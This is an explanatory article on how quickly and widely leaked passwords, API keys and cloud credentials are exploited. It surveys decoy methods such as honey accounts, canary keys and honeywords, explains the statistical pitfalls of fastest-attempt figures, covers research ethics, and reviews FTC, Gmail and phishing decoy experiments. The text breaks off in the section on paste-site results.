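# How quickly and how widely leaked credentials and stolen keys are exploited

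## What happens between a leak and its misuse

A credential is any secret that proves identity to a computer system, such as a password or an API key. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian counted about 29 million secrets newly exposed on the code-hosting site GitHub in 2025, though the company sells tools for finding such leaks. Passwords leak in even larger numbers. For *Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?* (2017), Thomas, Li and colleagues gathered 1.9 billion usernames and passwords that criminals were trading on forums or posting publicly.

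Outsiders try some leaked credentials within minutes and others only after months, and some they seem never to try. To measure how often each happens, researchers leak decoys and watch who uses them, or study login records, scans of exposed keys and reports on real break-ins. Their results differ, partly because leaking a password on a criminal forum is very different from leaking a cloud key in a code repository, and partly because "how quickly" and "how widely" can each mean several things.

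### What each kind of credential opens

A leaked password usually comes with a username and opens one person's account, but it can also open other accounts because people reuse passwords. Thomas and colleagues found that 7% of people exposed in data breaches at companies other than Google were still using the exposed password for their Google account. Whoever controls an email account can also reset the passwords of other accounts tied to it. Criminals exploit password reuse through credential stuffing, the automated testing of username and password pairs leaked from one site against other sites. A correct password does not always get them in. Google, for example, also checks where a login comes from and on what device, and may refuse it.

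API keys often lack that second line of defence. An API (application programming interface) is the part of an online service that other programs use, and an API key is a string that gives a program access to the service. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices*, a help page for customers of the company's AI models, compares the key to a credit card number because someone else can use it and the owner gets the bill.

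An access token represents a permission already granted to a user or program. Many are bearer tokens, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines as tokens that anyone who holds them can use without further proof of identity. The amount of access a token gives varies widely. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, scanned about 10 million websites as they stood in September 2025 and found 119 exposed GitHub tokens that worked. Together these gave access to 9,720 code repositories, 4,270 of them private. One token gave access to 3,496 repositories, while others gave access to none.

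A cloud access key lets a program control the computers, storage and databases that a customer rents from a cloud provider. An Amazon Web Services (AWS) key consists of an identifier and a secret, and AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users* explains that programs use them to sign their requests. Anyone who holds both has the same level of access as the owner, according to AWS's *Secure access keys*. In 2016 attackers found an AWS key in code on GitHub and used it to enter the systems of the ride-hailing company Uber, exposing the data of 57 million people. AWS also issues temporary credentials that expire after a short time, but a long-term key works until someone revokes it.

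A server uses a private key, the secret half of a mathematically linked pair, to prove its identity to visitors. Anyone else who holds the key could impersonate the server, possibly on machines whose logs the real owner never sees. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (2023) reports thousands of private keys inside publicly downloadable software packages, including 6,447 whose file names suggested that they secured connections to websites or similar services.

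### From exposure to revocation

In this invented example, a small travel agency has an API key for the online translation service its website uses. On day 0 a developer publishes a new version of the site. The software that packs the site's code into a single file for visitors' browsers copies the key into that file. The key is now exposed, meaning that outsiders can get it, and nobody at the agency notices. This mistake is common. When Demir and colleagues told organisations about keys on their websites, 53 acknowledged the report, and 39 of those had not known the keys were exposed.

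On day 9, the key is discovered by a stranger's program that collects web pages and searches them for text shaped like a key. Many services issue keys in a recognisable format, which helps both these programs and defenders who scan for leaks. The agency cannot tell that the key has been discovered, because its server records only another visitor downloading a file.

The stranger then needs to know whether the key works, because most strings that look like credentials are useless. Demir and colleagues began with about 2 million candidates and confirmed only 1,748 as valid. The great majority of the rest were harmless strings that matched a very loose pattern, but others were real keys that their owners had already revoked. To check, the researchers sent each service a request that could only confirm whether the credential was active. The stranger runs a similar test, still on day 9, and gets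 an answer. This test is the first event in the story that the translation service can record against the key.

Many people who log in to a leaked account do nothing else, at least for a while. In *What Happens After You Are Pwnd*, Onaolapo, Mariconti and Stringhini (2016) leaked the passwords of 100 decoy Gmail accounts and recorded 326 accesses over seven months. In 224 of them, the visitor only logged in. The researchers acknowledge that some of these visitors may have been experienced criminals who looked around, suspected a trap and left, so the proportion could be lower for real accounts.

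The next stage is use or resale. The stranger has nothing to translate and offers the key on a forum, where two buyers buy it on day 20 and run large jobs at the agency's expense. For passwords, Comparitech's *Where do leaked passwords end up?* (2026) describes a supply chain that runs from theft through wholesale, trade and aggregation to end use. The data is not always sold. In the 2022 database of one forum, BreachForums, Comparitech counted 6,081 threads giving breached data away and 4,386 selling it. Researchers have a much harder time seeing what buyers do afterwards. Marjanov and Hutchings (2025), in *SoK*, a review of research on stolen data markets since 2010, say this is why some researchers use decoys.

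On day 30 the agency gets its bill, and the developer deletes the key from the website. The buyers keep using it, because deleting a key from a page doesn't remove the copies people have already made, including those in web archives. Only revoking the key, which makes it stop working, shuts them out, and the agency doesn't do that until day 34. Real owners often stop at deletion. Within two weeks of the warnings from Demir and colleagues, the number of exposed credentials on the affected sites had fallen by 50%, but the number that still worked had fallen by only about 26%.

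Someone other than the owner can also revoke a key much earlier. GitHub scans public code for credentials issued by participating companies and alerts the issuer, which then decides what to do, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners*. Anthropic deactivates its exposed keys automatically. AWS blocks certain risky actions and notifies the customer, but leaves the key partly working to avoid bringing down the customer's systems. If the agency's key had been in a public GitHub repository and the translation service had taken part in the scheme, the service might have revoked the key on day 0.

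### Leak channels

A leak channel is the place or route through which others learn a credential. A channel's most important feature is how many people can read it.

Anyone can read a public code repository, a published software package or the code behind a web page, and credentials mostly get into these by accident. Thieves deliberately post credentials on paste sites, where users share plain text, and on forums that anyone can join. Several strangers can find a public leak at once, but defenders can find it too, which is why GitHub can scan for leaked credentials.

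In phishing, a fake login page tricks the victim into typing in a password. Information-stealing malware copies credentials from an infected computer, and some of this malware, called keyloggers, records what the victim types. In a database breach, an intruder takes a company's whole table of user accounts. In each case the credential goes first to one thief or group, and the owner may have no sign of the theft. Thomas and colleagues estimated that the stolen password matched the victim's current Google password for 25% of phishing victims, 12% of keylogger victims and 7% of breach victims. Breached tables may be years old by the time anyone outside sees them, and many hold scrambled passwords that the thief must first crack.

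Some credentials that are first sold privately later become public. Thomas and colleagues designed their collection method expecting leaks sold privately to eventually appear for free, and they describe breaches from around 2012 to 2014 that had only recently reached public forums and paste sites. But many credentials stay private. The team extracted about 123 million credentials from 3,527 public documents and 1.8 billion from just 258 leaks on members-only forums, so a researcher who watches only public sources misses most leaked credentials.

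Some leaks fit neither group. GitGuardian attributes about 28% of the incidents it studied to collaboration and productivity tools such as workplace chat, where a key may be visible only to colleagues until an intruder gains access.

### Three things to measure

Time to first attempt is the time from a credential's exposure to the first recorded attempt by an outsider to use it. For the agency's key, it is 9 days. A credential that nobody tries has no time to first attempt. If researchers leak ten keys, see three tried within an hour and stop watching after a month, the average covers only those three. Outsiders might try the other seven later or not at all.

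Breadth means both the share of leaked credentials that anyone tries and the number of distinct parties who try each one. Three parties, the finder and two buyers, used the agency's key. Counting parties is difficult. Google's records, on which Onaolapo and colleagues relied, distinguish visitors by a browser cookie, so one person with two browsers would look like two visitors.

The exposure window is the time during which outsiders can find a credential that is still valid. The agency's key has a window of 34 days, assuming that archived copies of the page stayed up after the developer cleaned the live one. Counting only the live page gives 30 days. Demir and colleagues used old snapshots of the web to find that the working credentials in their sample had been on public pages for an average of 12 months.

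Time to first attempt, breadth and window can vary separately because different people control them. Time to first attempt depends largely on whether anyone is watching the channel where the credential leaked. Breadth depends largely on how many people can read that channel and what they think the credential is worth. The window, which is how long the credential keeps working, depends mostly on the owner and the provider. A key on an obscure web page can stay valid for years without anyone trying it. If a key leaks in a busy repository, several strangers may try it in the hour before its provider disables it.

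In the Gmail experiment, 80% of the recorded accesses to accounts leaked on paste sites came within 25 days, compared with 40% for accounts whose passwords the researchers had let malware steal. However, a larger share of the malware accounts was eventually visited (19 of 20, compared with 41 of 50 on paste sites), though the sample was small. Visits to the malware accounts also jumped about 30 and 100 days after the leak. Onaolapo and colleagues suspect that the original thieves had come back or had sold the passwords, because the later visitors searched through the mail while the earlier ones had only logged in.

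### Why owners need the numbers

The harm from a leaked secret depends on what kind it is and how long its owner takes to revoke it, according to *Pushed by Accident* (2022), which surveyed 109 developers and interviewed 14 more. If revoking a secret took no work and disrupted nothing, every owner could do it at the first suspicion, and the speed of attackers would hardly matter. GitHub's *Full exposure* recommends that owners treat any public leak as complete from the moment it happens and replace the secret at once, without spending time trying to work out who saw it.

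But revoking a key stops every program that relies on it until someone installs a new one. AWS designed its partial block around this problem, and Demir and colleagues suggest it as one reason so many owners deleted keys without revoking them. An owner choosing between an outage tonight and an orderly replacement next week needs to know how much misuse is likely in that week. If the first attempts typically come within minutes, even revoking the key tonight is too late, and only automatic revocation will help.

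Someone may have found a key that sat on a public page for a year, even if its owner sees no strange charges and receives no complaints. In the Gmail results, most visitors left no trace beyond the login itself, and some came months after the leak. The likelihood depends on what share of the keys leaked in that channel outsiders try. If they try nearly all of them, a quiet year is poor evidence of safety, but if they try one in a hundred, the owner may well have been lucky. That share matters more for a secret that no one can revoke, such as the weights of an AI model, the file of learned numbers that lets its holder run the model.

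## How researchers record attempts to use a leaked credential

Outside researchers usually can't see an online service's login records, so many of them leak decoy credentials and record attempts to use them. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, so once the researchers remove their own test logins, almost all the remaining attempts come from strangers. How much the researchers learn depends on the type of decoy. An email account can reveal what a visitor read and wrote, while a cloud key reveals little more than when someone tried it, from which internet address and with what software.

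### Honey accounts

A honey account is a decoy account whose credentials researchers leak so they can record every access. Onaolapo and colleagues, who ran the Gmail experiment at University College London, published the code for their honey accounts.

The accounts first had to look as if real people used them. The team created them by hand, because Google required phone verification after a few sign-ups from one internet address. They gave each account an invented owner at an invented company and filled it with 200 to 300 emails from Enron, an energy company whose executives' mail became public as evidence in its bankruptcy case. They changed the names and moved the dates to shortly before the experiment.

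Inside each account, the team hid a script in a spreadsheet. Whenever someone opened, starred or sent an email, the script sent a notification to a separate mailbox, and it also sent copies of any drafts. Once a day it sent a "heartbeat" message to show that the account still worked, so the team could tell an account that nobody had visited from one that Google had shut down.

The script could not record where visitors came from. Gmail shows that on the account's recent activity page, so the team wrote a second program that regularly logged in through a web browser and saved a copy of the page. The copies gave the time of each access, an approximate location, details of the visitor's browser and computer, and a cookie identifier. The program's own logins also appeared on the page, so the team deleted every access from its own addresses or from the city where its equipment stood. This also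 removed any real visitors from that city.

To stop visitors from sending spam, the team changed each account's default sender address to one on a mail server they controlled. This server, called a sink server, saved outgoing messages to disk without delivering them.

Leaking a password through malware took more work than posting it on a paste site. The team first discarded malware whose operators' servers no longer responded, since it could not have delivered a password to anyone. They then infected a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, and had a script log in to Gmail on that machine. The malware copied the password and sent it to its operator. The team then deleted the machine and repeated the process with another piece of malware and another account.

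For the experiment, Google switched off its suspicious-login filter on these accounts. Onaolapo and colleagues say the filter would have blocked most accesses. Their data therefore show how many people try a leaked password, but overstate how often those people would get into an ordinary Gmail account. Google left its other abuse detection running and blocked 42 of the 100 accounts, which cut their records short.

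Researchers without such help have to rely on what a service tells its ordinary customers. Wardle and Blasco Alis (2019), in *How long does it take to get owned?*, created "honey identities", which were fictional people with accounts on six public websites. They monitored the accounts through login-notice emails, security codes sent by text message and decoys hidden inside the accounts. They could tell from a text message that someone was trying to log in, but rarely from where, or even to which account. They also set up a website and mail server for a fictional financial company to get the detailed logs that normally only a service's operator has.

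### Canary keys

A canary key is a decoy API or cloud key that raises an alert when anyone uses it. Companies mostly use canary keys to detect break-ins, by leaving one on a server or in a private code repository where an intruder might copy it and try it. Researchers can publish the same kind of key and wait for someone to use it.

In *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens*, Bourke and Grzelak (2018) describe a system they built for the software company Atlassian to produce decoy AWS keys in bulk. Each key is real, but its policy denies every action on every resource. When someone tries a key, AWS refuses the request and logs the attempt. A small program searches the log for the decoys' identifiers, looks up where the team left the key that was used, and sends an email or pages someone. The log entry includes the caller's internet address, the software that made the call and the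 action the caller attempted.

The refusal makes the key safe to leak but limits what researchers can learn, because a thief hoping to mine cryptocurrency and a volunteer hoping to warn the owner may send the same first request and get the same error. One person can also produce many log entries. Bourke and Grzelak found that most visitors tried one or two actions, while some ran scripts that attempted everything an AWS key can do. Researchers therefore have to group each party's calls before counting parties.

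Anyone can get a canary key without building a system like Atlassian's. In 2017 the security company Thinkst added AWS keys to its free Canarytokens service (*Canarytokens' new member*, 2017). The user enters an email address for alerts and a reminder of where they will leave the key. The key belongs to an AWS account that Thinkst runs, so it gives a thief no access to the user's systems.

Alerts take between 2 and 30 minutes to pass through Amazon's logging, according to Thinkst's *How do I create an AWS API Key Canarytoken*. This delay hardly matters when the key is only meant to reveal an intrusion. But when first attempts come within minutes, a researcher who times them by the arrival of the email instead of the time in the log could easily double the measured time to first use.

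The log has also had gaps, because a small number of AWS functions did not record their own use. A careful intruder might have used one to test a key unnoticed. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) explains how the company closed this gap with a separate AWS report on when each key was last used. AWS produces this report at most once every four hours, and it is less detailed than the log, giving only the latest use and the service involved, with no internet address. If two people used the same key between reports and the log missed both, they would look like one person.

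Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes how a canary key caught a real intruder. In April 2025, someone exploited a flaw in the company's automated build process on GitHub and copied secrets, including planted AWS keys. The intruder then ran TruffleHog, a program that finds credentials and checks whether they work, and the check set off the alarm. Canary keys work because a thief usually has to try a stolen key to learn what it can do.

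### Honeywords

Honeywords are decoy passwords that a website stores in its database next to the real ones. Juels and Rivest (2013) proposed them in *Honeywords* as a way to detect that someone has stolen the database and cracked its scrambled passwords.

In the honeyword scheme, the site stores 20 scrambled passwords for each user, of which one is real and 19 are decoys called honeywords. A separate, well-protected computer, the honeychecker, stores only the position of the real password in each user's list. When someone logs in, the site scrambles the password they typed and looks for it in the list. If it isn't there, the person has entered an ordinary wrong password. If it is there, the site sends its position to the honeychecker, which raises an alarm if that position belongs to a honeyword. Users never learn their honeywords, so anyone who types one has very probably taken it from a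 stolen copy of the database.

If the decoys look just like real passwords, a thief who has cracked all 20 has a 5% chance of picking the right one. Juels and Rivest suggest that much weaker decoys, with only a 25% chance of catching the thief at each account, might still be enough to detect large-scale abuse. If the chances at different accounts are independent, a thief who tries ten accounts would set off at least one alarm about 94% of the time.

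Honeywords detect only the theft of a password database. Phishing and malware capture the password that the victim types, so the thief never encounters the decoys. An alarm shows when someone first used a honeyword, but to calculate the time from theft to first attempt, the site would still have to work out when the intruder took the database.

The scheme is weaker against thieves who already know a user's passwords from other sites. People often choose similar passwords across sites, so the real one may stand out from the honeywords. A site can make the honeywords more like the real password, but then someone who knows the password and has stolen nothing can guess a honeyword and cause a false alarm. In *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy*, Huang, Bauer and Reiter (2023) tested existing methods for generating honeywords and found none that kept both missed thefts and false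 alarms low for passwords users had chosen themselves.

In *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security*, Das and Kundu (2025) write that no major login platform had adopted honeywords by 2025, partly because there was no standard way to add them to common login software. Measurements of how quickly people use leaked credentials therefore come mainly from other methods.

### What decoys miss and miscount

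Some decoys are still untouched when a study ends, but outsiders may try them later. For more than two months in the Gmail experiment, nobody entered the ten accounts leaked on Russian paste sites, so a two-month study would have recorded all ten as untouched.

A decoy may also stay untouched because few people had a chance to find it. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, ran a server that imitated AI services and included planted keys among its decoys. In eight weeks it received 24,192 requests from 2,342 internet addresses, and none of them used a planted key. This is poor evidence that thieves ignore AI keys, because a passive decoy records the abuse of its keys only once they are in circulation, as Hammouchi and Lenzini point out. Someone who found a key might also try it with the real company whose key format it copied, and the decoy server would not record that attempt.

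Other attempts come from people who mean no harm. Security companies search public code for exposed keys and test what they find. In *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?*, Pack (2024) describes a small test with a decoy AWS key on GitHub, in which almost all the attempts came from one company. Grafana Labs advises against putting many canary keys in public repositories for this reason, and its own staff set off several while looking around. These attempts still show that outsiders can find and test a credential, but counting them as attacks would overstate how quickly and how widely criminals act.

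Internet addresses help to separate the two groups, because some scanning services publish the addresses they use. Hammouchi and Lenzini recognised a substantial share of their visitors this way. But a criminal or a researcher can use a virtual private network (VPN), which replaces the user's address with its own. Errors in the researchers' own equipment can be worse, because a common way of running server software replaces every visitor's address with a single internal one without warning. With that setup, the 2,342 addresses in the InferD data would have appeared as one.

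Attackers may recognise a decoy and leave it alone. TruffleHog identifies the free version of Thinkst's AWS keys without contacting AWS, according to Grafana Labs, so a thief who uses it could discard such a key without triggering the alert. The Gmail accounts also had weaknesses as they received no new mail after the leak, and in two of them a visitor opened an automatic message warning that the hidden script was using too much computer time.

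Making decoys more convincing should help, but there is little evidence on how much. In *PHANTOM*, Weinberg (2026) compared 32 decoys made from generic templates with 32 that used an organisation's own server and project names. Weinberg tested "human acceptance" with a formula that gave higher scores to decoys containing the organisation's names. All of the tailored decoys passed, compared with 6% of the generic ones. No human attackers took part, and real thieves may judge the decoys differently.

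A visitor who changes the password of a honey account can lock the researchers out, as happened with 36 of the Gmail accounts. The program that read the activity page could no longer log in, so the team couldn't count later visitors or tell how long earlier ones kept returning. The visitors who changed passwords all came through paste sites and forums, not malware, so the number of visitors is more likely to be underestimated for the public leaks than for the malware leaks.

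A thief who copies a credential and stores it leaves no trace on the decoy. Bourke and Grzelak saw signs of this when they posted AWS keys on a little-known paste site. Each post got about 60 page views within minutes and then hardly any more. The attempts came between 12 hours and about two days later, and outsiders tried only 9% of the keys during the week they were active. Bourke and Grzelak think someone had almost certainly recorded the keys within minutes. If so, the time to first attempt mostly measured how long the collectors waited, and some may have tried a key after it had stopped working.

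The form of a leak also affects how many attempts researchers record. Wardle and Blasco Alis posted some passwords as plain text and others in scrambled form. Within a month, outsiders had entered every account with a plain-text password, but nobody had used a scrambled one, although a common word list would have cracked them in seconds. A weak password on a decoy can instead inflate the count, because someone may guess it without seeing the leak. Researchers can check for this by watching their decoys for a while before leaking them.

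### Why the fastest attempt says little

Reports on decoy experiments often lead with the shortest time anyone took to try a leaked credential. That number depends heavily on how many decoys the researchers leaked.

Suppose a team leaks 100 decoys, and the time to first attempt on each follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 hours. An untouched decoy then has the same chance of receiving its first attempt in the next minute, however long ago it was leaked. The chance that a decoy is still untouched after *t* hours is e^(−*t*/10).

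If the decoys are independent, the chance that all 100 are still untouched after *t* hours is e^(−*t*/10) multiplied by itself 100 times, or e^(−10*t*). The time to the fastest attempt therefore also follows an exponential distribution, with a mean of 6 minutes, although the mean for each decoy is still 10 hours.

| Decoys leaked | Expected time to the fastest attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours |
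| 10 | 1 hour |
| 100 | 6 minutes |
| 1,000 | 36 seconds |

Attackers behave identically in every row. Outsiders have tried half the decoys after about 6.9 hours (the median), however many the team leaks. With 100 decoys, about 90 are still untouched after the first hour, and the last one is tried after 52 hours on average. A headline saying that criminals try leaked passwords within 6 minutes would be accurate for one decoy but badly wrong for most of the others.

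Wardle and Blasco Alis reported that someone used one of their leaked passwords after 34 minutes. If times to first use follow an exponential distribution, a fastest time of 34 minutes among 5 decoys would suggest a mean of about 3 hours, while the same time among 100 decoys would suggest about 57 hours. These estimates are rough because a single fastest time varies a great deal by chance. Wardle and Blasco Alis say that answering the question in their title properly would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of honey identities.

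The fastest time also doesn't show how many decoys are never tried. Suppose that outsiders try only 30 of the 100 decoys, again after a mean of 10 hours. The expected fastest attempt comes after 20 minutes, which sounds almost as alarming as 6 minutes, even though 70 decoys are never tried. The median time for the 30 is still 6.9 hours. The full set of 100 has no median because fewer than half ever receive an attempt. An owner deciding what to do about a leaked key needs to know both that outsiders tried 30% of the decoys during the study and that half of those attempts came within 7 hours.

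Decoys that researchers post together are not independent. If one program reads a page with 100 passwords and tries them all in a single run, the researchers have only one independent observation. If the program takes 10 hours on average to arrive, the expected time to the first attempt is also about 10 hours, and the other 99 decoys add almost no information.

Spacing out the leaks doesn't always produce independent measurements. Bourke and Grzelak posted new keys every half hour for about a week. Outsiders tried 82% of the keys posted on a little-known code-hosting site, and every attempt came 30 minutes after the leak, give or take 15 seconds. If strangers had found the keys independently and at random, the times would have been widely scattered. Bourke and Grzelak suspect automated searching combined with a 30-minute delay before new keys appeared in the site's search results. If they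 are right, the nearly identical times amount to one measurement of how that site's search worked that week. Researchers can guard against this by using several sites over a longer period and reporting the number of separate leaks as well as the number of decoys.

### The ethics of leaking decoys

A criminal can use a working email account even if its owner is invented. In the Gmail experiment, one visitor used three of the accounts to write messages demanding bitcoin from people exposed by the breach of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. These blackmail messages went to the researchers' sink server instead of to the victims. The server could catch only outgoing email, so it did not stop another visitor from using a honey account to register on a forum for trading stolen payment cards.

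The team also gave Google a list of all the accounts, so that Google could watch them if a visitor found the scripts and locked the researchers out, as Onaolapo, Mariconti and Stringhini explain in *Harvesting Wild Honey from Webmail Beehives*. They limited the network speed and lifetime of the infected virtual machines, so that the malware could do little damage to other people's computers. Canary keys pose less risk because they don't give access to anything. For their imitation AI services, Hammouchi and Lenzini had the operating system block every new outgoing connection, so that an intruder couldn't use the server to attack anyone else even if the server's software had a flaw.

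Decoy studies also depend on deceiving people who have not agreed to take part, because asking for consent would ruin the experiment. US rules allow a review board, a committee that checks research on people, to waive consent under conditions that Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) set out in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*. The study must pose no more than minimal risk, must not harm the participants' rights or welfare, and must be impractical without the waiver. Where appropriate, the researchers must tell participants more afterwards. The Gmail team obtained approval from its university's board. *Victim as a Service* (2025), which describes a system that deceives scammers by posing as a victim, reports that a board waived consent and approved the deception.

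Researchers disagree about how much they owe the people they deceive. Hammouchi and Lenzini argue that their decoys do not burden anyone who isn't already scanning or breaking into systems. That argument is harder to make for a password posted in public. Wardle and Blasco Alis believed that all their visitors were merely curious, although one visitor deleted a decoy's entire Google account. Sen and colleagues, who discuss the Gmail study, say that researchers must store records of visits securely and avoid identifying the visitors.

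*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) accepts that security research may harm attackers by design, and calls for weighing that harm against the protection of others. It warns that overly strict ethics rules could leave defenders further behind attackers, who follow no such rules. But *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) holds that no amount of deception is justified if a study would significantly harm bystanders.

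A study of decoy keys may need ethical review even if it seems to involve only computers. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) bases the need for review on whether the research could harm people, including those who are not its subjects. Its four principles are respect for persons, maximising benefits while minimising harm, fairness in who bears the risks, and respect for law and the public interest. The guidance also covers researchers at companies and people working alone, some of whom have no review board. For them, the report recommends tools for assessing their own work before they begin.

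## Experiments with decoy consumer accounts

In spring 2017 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, invented about 100 consumers and posted their details online to see whether anyone would use them. Each consumer had a name, address, phone number, email address, password and one means of payment (a credit card number, an online payment account or a bitcoin wallet). Yeung and Salsburg explain in *Tracking the Use of Leaked Consumer Data* that the team posted the same list twice and logged attempts to access the email and payment accounts or charge the cards. The team began monitoring a week before the first posting as a control.

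The list went up on a public paste site on 27 April and again on 4 May, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrooks tried to steal these identities in just nine minutes*. Most of the passwords did not work for any account, and the list did not show which account each one was for. A few did work for the email accounts, but the FTC had protected those with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to the owner's phone, so most of the login attempts in the study must have failed.

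| | Control week | Week after first posting | Week after second posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views of the posting | – | about 100 | about 550 |
| Time to first attempt | – | 1.5 hours | 9 minutes |
| All attempts | 1 | 119 | 1,108 |
| Attempts on email accounts | 1 | 47 | 466 |

Over the two weeks, visitors tried to charge $12,825.53 to the cards. They made 441 attempts, averaging about $29, at businesses that included hotels, a pizza place and an online dating service. The largest was for $2,697.75 at a clothing website. The total overstates what the thieves could have taken, because it includes preauthorisations (temporary holds that merchants use to check a card) and repeated attempts at the same purchase.

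The study's firmest result is the rise from 1 attempt to 119. The posting almost certainly caused the increase, because it was the main change between the two weeks and the accounts stayed the same.

The difference between the two postings is much harder to interpret. A Twitter bot that looks for leaked data had picked up the second posting, which probably explains the extra views. But the team had also changed the format and the time of day, and anyone who saved the first list could still have been using it in the second week. Attempts rose faster than views, from about 1.2 per view to 2.0, so the larger audience probably doesn't fully explain the increase in attempts.

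A tenfold gap between two first-attempt times can also easily arise by chance. Suppose the postings were equally attractive, so that both times come from the same exponential distribution. The chance that one time is at least *k* times the other is then 2/(*k* + 1). For *k* = 10, this is 2/11, or about 18%.

One internet address made 44 attempts on the email accounts, so a few persistent visitors could account for much of the rise from 119 to 1,108 attempts. The rise would be far too large for chance if each attempt were independent, but repeated attempts by one visitor are not independent. To measure the effect of publicity, researchers would have to post many lists and randomly choose which to publicise.

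Publicity may not be enough to get leaked passwords used. In 2018, for the thesis *How long does it take to get owned?*, Wardle leaked the passwords of 11 honey identities on paste sites and recorded five accesses in six weeks. A Twitter bot detected one of the pastes within three minutes, and that paste received far more early views than the others, but nobody used the passwords in it, which were in scrambled form.

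### The same kind of account in three channels

The Gmail experiment at University College London (UCL) allows a better comparison between channels because one team leaked similar accounts in several ways. Onaolapo and colleagues monitored the accounts from 25 June 2015 to 16 February 2016.

| Leak channel | Accounts leaked | Accounts entered | Accesses | Share of accesses in the first 25 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
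| Paste sites | 50 | 41 | 144 | 80% |
| Open forums | 30 | 30 | 125 | 60% |
| Malware | 20 | 19 | 57 | 40% |

The last column gives the share of all recorded visits that came by day 25, not the share of accounts that someone had entered by then. It makes the paste sites and forums look somewhat faster than they were, because the team missed late visits to accounts whose passwords someone had changed. Still, a difference in speed makes sense, since a password stolen by malware initially reached only the malware's operator.

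Visitors only logged in during 224 accesses and looked for valuable information in 82, the next most common activity. They sent email from only eight accounts. Visitors who got the credentials from paste sites changed the password in about 20% of their accesses. Those who got them from forums were the most likely to look through the mail, doing so in about 30% of their accesses. Those who got them through malware never sent spam.

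The malware visitors also hid themselves much better. Of their 57 accesses, 56 came through Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, compared with 28 of the 144 paste-site accesses and 48 of the 125 forum accesses. Google could not identify the browser in any of the malware accesses.

It is unclear who was behind the bursts of visits to the malware accounts around days 30 and 100. The later visitors tried many accounts at once and searched them for anything valuable. A buyer with a new batch of passwords would probably do the same, and Onaolapo and colleagues suggest that the malware's operators had sold them. But an operator who had first checked that the passwords worked, and came back weeks later to exploit them, would leave the same record. Nobody observed a sale, and Tor hides whether the visitors around day 100 were the same people as before. Each burst may also be the work of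 a single party, in which case the dates show only when one or two criminals happened to use a batch of passwords, and a repeat of the experiment could easily find bursts on other days.

Among accounts leaked on paste sites, the choice of site mattered a great deal. Strangers entered most of these accounts within days, but no one entered the ten leaked on Russian paste sites for more than two months. At least one of those ten must have been entered eventually, since strangers entered 41 paste-site accounts in total and only 40 had been leaked on other paste sites. Onaolapo and colleagues suggest that few criminals may read the Russian sites, or that readers may have doubted the accounts were real.

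Some visitors clearly read the leaks carefully. For 20 of the paste-site accounts, the team had included an invented owner's date of birth and location in the UK or the US. Excluding Tor users, the median distance from the centre of the advertised US area was 939 km for visitors to the "American" accounts and 7,900 km for visitors to accounts with no location. The visitors were probably trying to get past security checks that flag logins from unusual places. For the forum accounts, the corresponding differences were small enough to be due to chance.

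### Passwords typed into phishing pages

Researchers can also leak a password by typing it into a phishing page. For *Beyond Takeover*, the security company Imperva did this 200 times over nine months, using nearly 90 email, file-storage and social media accounts. Someone entered the account after 88 of the leaks (44%). Of those first visits, 46% came within 24 hours, 60% within 48 hours and 74% within a week. Imperva concluded that exploitation is usually not immediate.

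Agari's *Anatomy of a Compromised Account* (2022) seems to contradict this. Between October 2020 and March 2021, the email security company submitted passwords for invented employees to more than 8,000 phishing sites, using a different account for each. It recorded activity in nearly 40% of the accounts. By its count, people had logged in by hand to half of those accounts within 12 hours, 64% within a day and 91% within a week.

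Both companies calculated these percentages only from accounts that someone used, leaving out the majority that nobody touched. Visitors had used about 20% of all Imperva's leaked passwords after a day and 33% after a week, compared with about 25% and 36% of Agari's. These results are quite close, although the experiments involved different kinds of account and took place several years apart. The biggest remaining difference is that about a quarter of Imperva's first visits came after the first week, whereas Agari found that accounts nobody had entered by then almost always stayed untouched.

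Either headline could mislead the owner of a phished password. In Agari's experiment, a password had about an 80% chance of going unused for the first 12 hours, not the 50% that "half within 12 hours" suggests. Thieves will probably never use a password they have ignored for a week, at least if it was entered on a phishing site like those in Agari's sample.

Agari's figures for logins by hand also leave out the fastest attempts. In 23% of the accounts with activity, a program tested the password immediately after Agari submitted it, because some phishing kits (ready-made software for running a fake login page) check each password as it arrives. In 15% of the accounts, a person logged in after the automated test. That test counts as the first attempt under the definition used here, so Agari's true times are shorter than its published ones. But 85% of the sites that ran such tests belonged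 to three families with shared features, so most of these instant attempts would disappear if the makers of three kits removed the check.

Attackers moved faster in Google's own test of 200 decoy accounts, entering a fifth of them within 30 minutes and half within 7 hours, according to Bloomberg's *Gone in 180 Seconds*.

It is less clear how many different people use a phished password. Of the 88 accounts that someone entered in Imperva's experiment, 30 had repeat visits, usually from a new internet address. Imperva assumed that a repeat visit within 48 hours came from the same person using an anonymity service, and that a later one came from someone who had bought the password from the thief. By that rule, buyers made 55% of the repeat visits. The rule is a guess, since the original thief could also return after 48 hours. Agari found that 64% of its accounts with activity had only one visit,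 while one account had 94 visits over four and a half months.

Imperva also tested whether thieves would try a stolen password elsewhere. It leaked the passwords for 70 accounts that contained clues to linked accounts with the same password. Visitors entered 46% of the 70 accounts, but only 16% of the visitors tried to move on to the linked ones. In Wardle's experiment, one of the five visitors tried a second service. These low figures don't show that password reuse is safe, because decoys record only attempts on accounts that the researchers created. If a thief tried the same email address and password at a bank or a shop, the attempt would not appear in the data.

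### Why paste-site results vary so much

*Email Babel* (Bernard-Jones, Onaolapo and Stringhini, 2017) found that accounts leaked on paste sites attracted activity very quickly. The researchers leaked 30 Gmail accounts on three paste sites, one ordinary and two on the dark web, which people can reach only with special software such as Tor. Within 15 days, there had been activity on 29 of the accounts.

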